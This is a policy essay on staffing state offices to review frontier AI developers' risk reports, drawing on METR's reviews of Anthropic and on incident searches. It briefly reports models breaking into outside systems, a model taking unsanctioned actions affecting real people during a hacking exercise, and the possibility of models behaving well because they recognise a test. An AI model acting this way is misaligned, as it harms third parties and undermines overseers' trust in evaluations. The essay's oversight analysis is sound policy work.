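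Sampling also works less well when harm is rare. A few hundred records from each group are usually enough to detect a moderate gap in a hiring tool's results. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for break-ins to outside computer systems (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It knew of four and found no others as serious. If each incident filled one transcript, a random sample of a million transcripts would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

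### What METR could see in October 2026

A state office may have to judge expert reviews like the one METR produced. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of a 186-page report on catastrophic risk that Anthropic published in August. That part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this part on eight claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment the company hasn't noticed is very unlikely and that the company has considered the right threats. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

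In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. METR did make small changes after hearing the company's comments.

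Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

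A state official who read only the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring. This matters in practice because Illinois lets developers redact the copies they send to the state.

METR has also drawn on evidence that a state office wouldn't have. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on whether the company's models could automate research. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it partly because of METR's own tests.

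More access can also change an auditor's conclusions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with its researchers from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

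To judge the October review, a state office would need the unredacted report, a record of what Anthropic could veto or change, and the right to question both Anthropic and METR. It would also need one or two people who know what to ask, such as whether a model behaved well in a test because it recognized the test. This takes far less work than repeating the review.

The office would also need a rule on what happens when reviewers find the evidence inadequate. The three state laws mostly require a developer to follow its own framework, so an official could agree with every criticism METR made and still have no violation to pursue.

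### Hire experts before the duty starts

Colorado's 2021 law gave the state's insurance division no new staff positions, and the division's draft testing rule contained a mistake that a statistician would probably have caught. The lesson that regulators should hire technical staff before writing rules carries over to frontier AI if early decisions shape later work. That seems likely in New York, where the new office can write its own reporting rules.

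A government can recruit technical experts, as the UK AI Security Institute has done, and they can find things that a company's paperwork wouldn't reveal. In a hacking exercise, the institute ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model 43 times. In nine runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Experts hired before the first filing could therefore have useful work to do, though a developer may hire them away before it arrives.

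The exercise could reach real people because the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. Even good testers need time to build a safe place to test, which is another reason to hire them early.

### Do not depend on complaints about harm that people cannot see

New York's hiring law produced two recorded complaints in two years, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them. The lesson applies to frontier AI only if the public can't see the important warning signs there either. A regulator would learn of 50 deaths without a complaint line, but it wants to find the near misses that come first, and most of those are in a developer's own records.

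An outside reviewer's involvement can help uncover an incident before the reviewer has read the records, as happened with Anthropic's break-ins. The company found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed that the search had missed some, and those contained a fourth incident, from January.

A state office could get some of the same benefit by asking each developer every quarter which records it searched, how it searched them, and what it left out. Complaints can still help, but they are most likely to come from a developer's employees, who can see what is going wrong. An office that can spare one person for complaints should make sure those employees know whom to call.

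### Do not let developers decide alone whether the law covers them

Nearly all the New York employers that answered Consumer Reports said the hiring law didn't apply to them, and nobody could check. The same problem arises whenever whether a law applies depends on facts that only the company knows. That is only partly true of frontier AI. Outsiders usually can't see how much computing power went into a model, but they can often find out whether a company had more than $500 million in revenue, the threshold in the three state laws and, as ArcaMax reported, in a draft federal bill.

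The leading AI developers are already well known, so states mostly don't need to spend staff time identifying them. But states do need staff to examine what happens inside these companies, because the developer decides whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, much as an insurer decides which of its models are high-risk.

LawAI, which commented on California's early policy work, recommended using computing power as a first filter and adding tests of what models can do. It also wanted legislators to name a body with the information and expertise to update the definitions. That body could start by asking each developer for a list of its models, including unreleased ones, and the date when most employees got access to each. METR found those dates useful, and collecting them takes no technical skill.

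### Do not let developers alone choose and pay their auditor

In Gujarat, false pollution reports fell by about 80% under a package of changes, one of which stopped factories from choosing their own auditors. This lesson applies to frontier AI only if evaluators also feel pressure to please developers. That pressure may not come mainly from payment, because developers can also decide how much evaluators see.

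*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, some of whom work from the same research center. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. However, METR published harsh criticism in October even though Anthropic held a veto over that review. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced looser terms for newer work. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026) said that a six-person METR team had nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors and that the company could not veto publication of its analysis.

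But developers still set these terms. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-level access. In November, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, but the agreements fell short of that promise, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The best argument against copying Gujarat's random assignment is that there are too few qualified evaluators. A developer might also share less with an evaluator it didn't choose. A state could still rotate the few there are and pay them from the fees it charges developers. It would be more important to give evaluators a legal right of access that developers can't withdraw, because it would then matter less who first suggested an evaluator.

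### Collect filings in one place and re-check a sample

State auditors re-checked published audits of hiring algorithms in New York City and found many potential violations that city staff had missed. Re-checking works when a second person can reach a definite answer, but critics can fairly object that there is no definite answer to whether a developer is right to call a risk "low".

Much of a risk report, though, consists of ordinary facts. METR found in May that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as negative. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in an automated safety filter that Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier. With six developers, an office could read every filing and check a sample of the claims in each. If 5% of the factual claims in a report were wrong, checking 10 would catch at least one error 40% of the time, and checking 30 would do so 79% of the time.

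For rare events, an office would do better to test the developer's search than to draw its own sample. It could hide known bad transcripts among the records and count how many the search finds. Anthropic's wider search found the four incidents the company already knew about, which is mildly reassuring. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time.

The first stage of Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. People could not have done this alone, since at one minute per transcript it would take 87 people a year. A state office should probably use another company's model, because Claude might overlook the same things again.

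Collecting developers' files in one place also creates a target for attackers. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models. In May, others tried to reach its internal data through a connection METR exposed by mistake, according to METR (2026). METR believes no sensitive information got out. A state office with six developers' unredacted files would be a more tempting target than METR, so it might keep a central index and have its staff read the most sensitive files on the developers' premises.

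### How many reviewers would this take?

A rough sum with invented inputs gives an idea of the scale. Suppose 6 developers each release 8 models or major updates a year, each release takes 12 reviewer-weeks, and a reviewer works 44 weeks a year:

6 × 8 × 12 / 44 ≈ 13 reviewers

The answer depends heavily on how thorough the review is.

| Assumption | Calculation | Reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 weeks per release | 576 / 44 | 13 |
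| 40 weeks per release | 1,920 / 44 | 44 |
| 40 weeks for half the releases, 2 weeks for the rest | 1,008 / 44 | 23 |
| A permanent team of six at each developer | 6 × 6 | 36 |

Forty reviewer-weeks isn't excessive. METR had access for about 11 weeks during its November review. If four people had worked on it full time, they would have spent 44 reviewer-weeks on one section of one company's report.

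Counting by release may also be the wrong approach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally. On that view, an office should assign people to companies, as in the last row. Apollo has a stake in this conclusion, since it evaluates models for a living and was moving toward this kind of work itself, but METR has also found that much of the important evidence concerns unreleased models.

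None of these figures includes lawyers, managers or security staff. Money is unlikely to be the limit, because finding 44 people able and willing to do the job would be much harder than paying them. If each reviewer cost $400,000 a year including overheads, a figure invented for illustration, 44 reviewers would cost $17.6 million a year. Six developers splitting this equally would each pay about $2.9 million, or 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the laws cover.

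### Who should employ them?

If California, New York and Illinois each hired 13 reviewers, 39 people would be reading much the same material. One shared team of 13, plus one person in each state to act on its findings, would take 16 people. The NAIC's specialists already help state actuaries with insurers' pricing models, and the three frontier laws are similar enough to make sharing practical. The states would have to agree on who hosts the team and whether their confidentiality rules let them exchange filings. New York is a natural host because it can write detailed rules and charge developers for the cost.

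States currently cooperate in more modest ways. AI CERTs, a company that sells training certificates, describes a multistate working group that gives lawmakers from smaller states access to expert testimony. The group helps them write bills but doesn't provide staff to read developers' reports. AI Now Institute's *Regulate AI Throughout the Entire Life Cycle of Development* calls on states to require independent testing and to give enforcement agencies money and in-house staff. Its approach would suit a large state better than a small one, which would struggle to keep even two specialists busy.

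Others would pool the expertise nationally. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the strength of a required check before release depends on the federal testing center's ability to keep up with every new model. It suggests that, with only about five leading developers to assess, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. The staffing calculation supports this, since even 44 people is a small team for a national government.

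A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would write the federal center into law but also override state regulation for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). States would have little reason to hire reviewers during that time, and if the federal center grew slowly, neither level of government would have enough reviewers.

Lawfare published a more basic objection to state offices, arguing that states should experiment with rules on how people use AI locally without affecting the technology everywhere else. New York City's hiring law meets that standard, but the state's frontier AI office does not. The objection would be stronger if a federal agency could demand what the states now require. Until one can, a state team would at least give the country some reviewers with legal authority.

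A letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) predicts that AI will advance faster than government can act, and urges developers to negotiate a shared limit on their pace that outsiders can verify. Verifying this would take many of the same skills as reviewing risk reports, so states would compete with the verifiers for the same few people.
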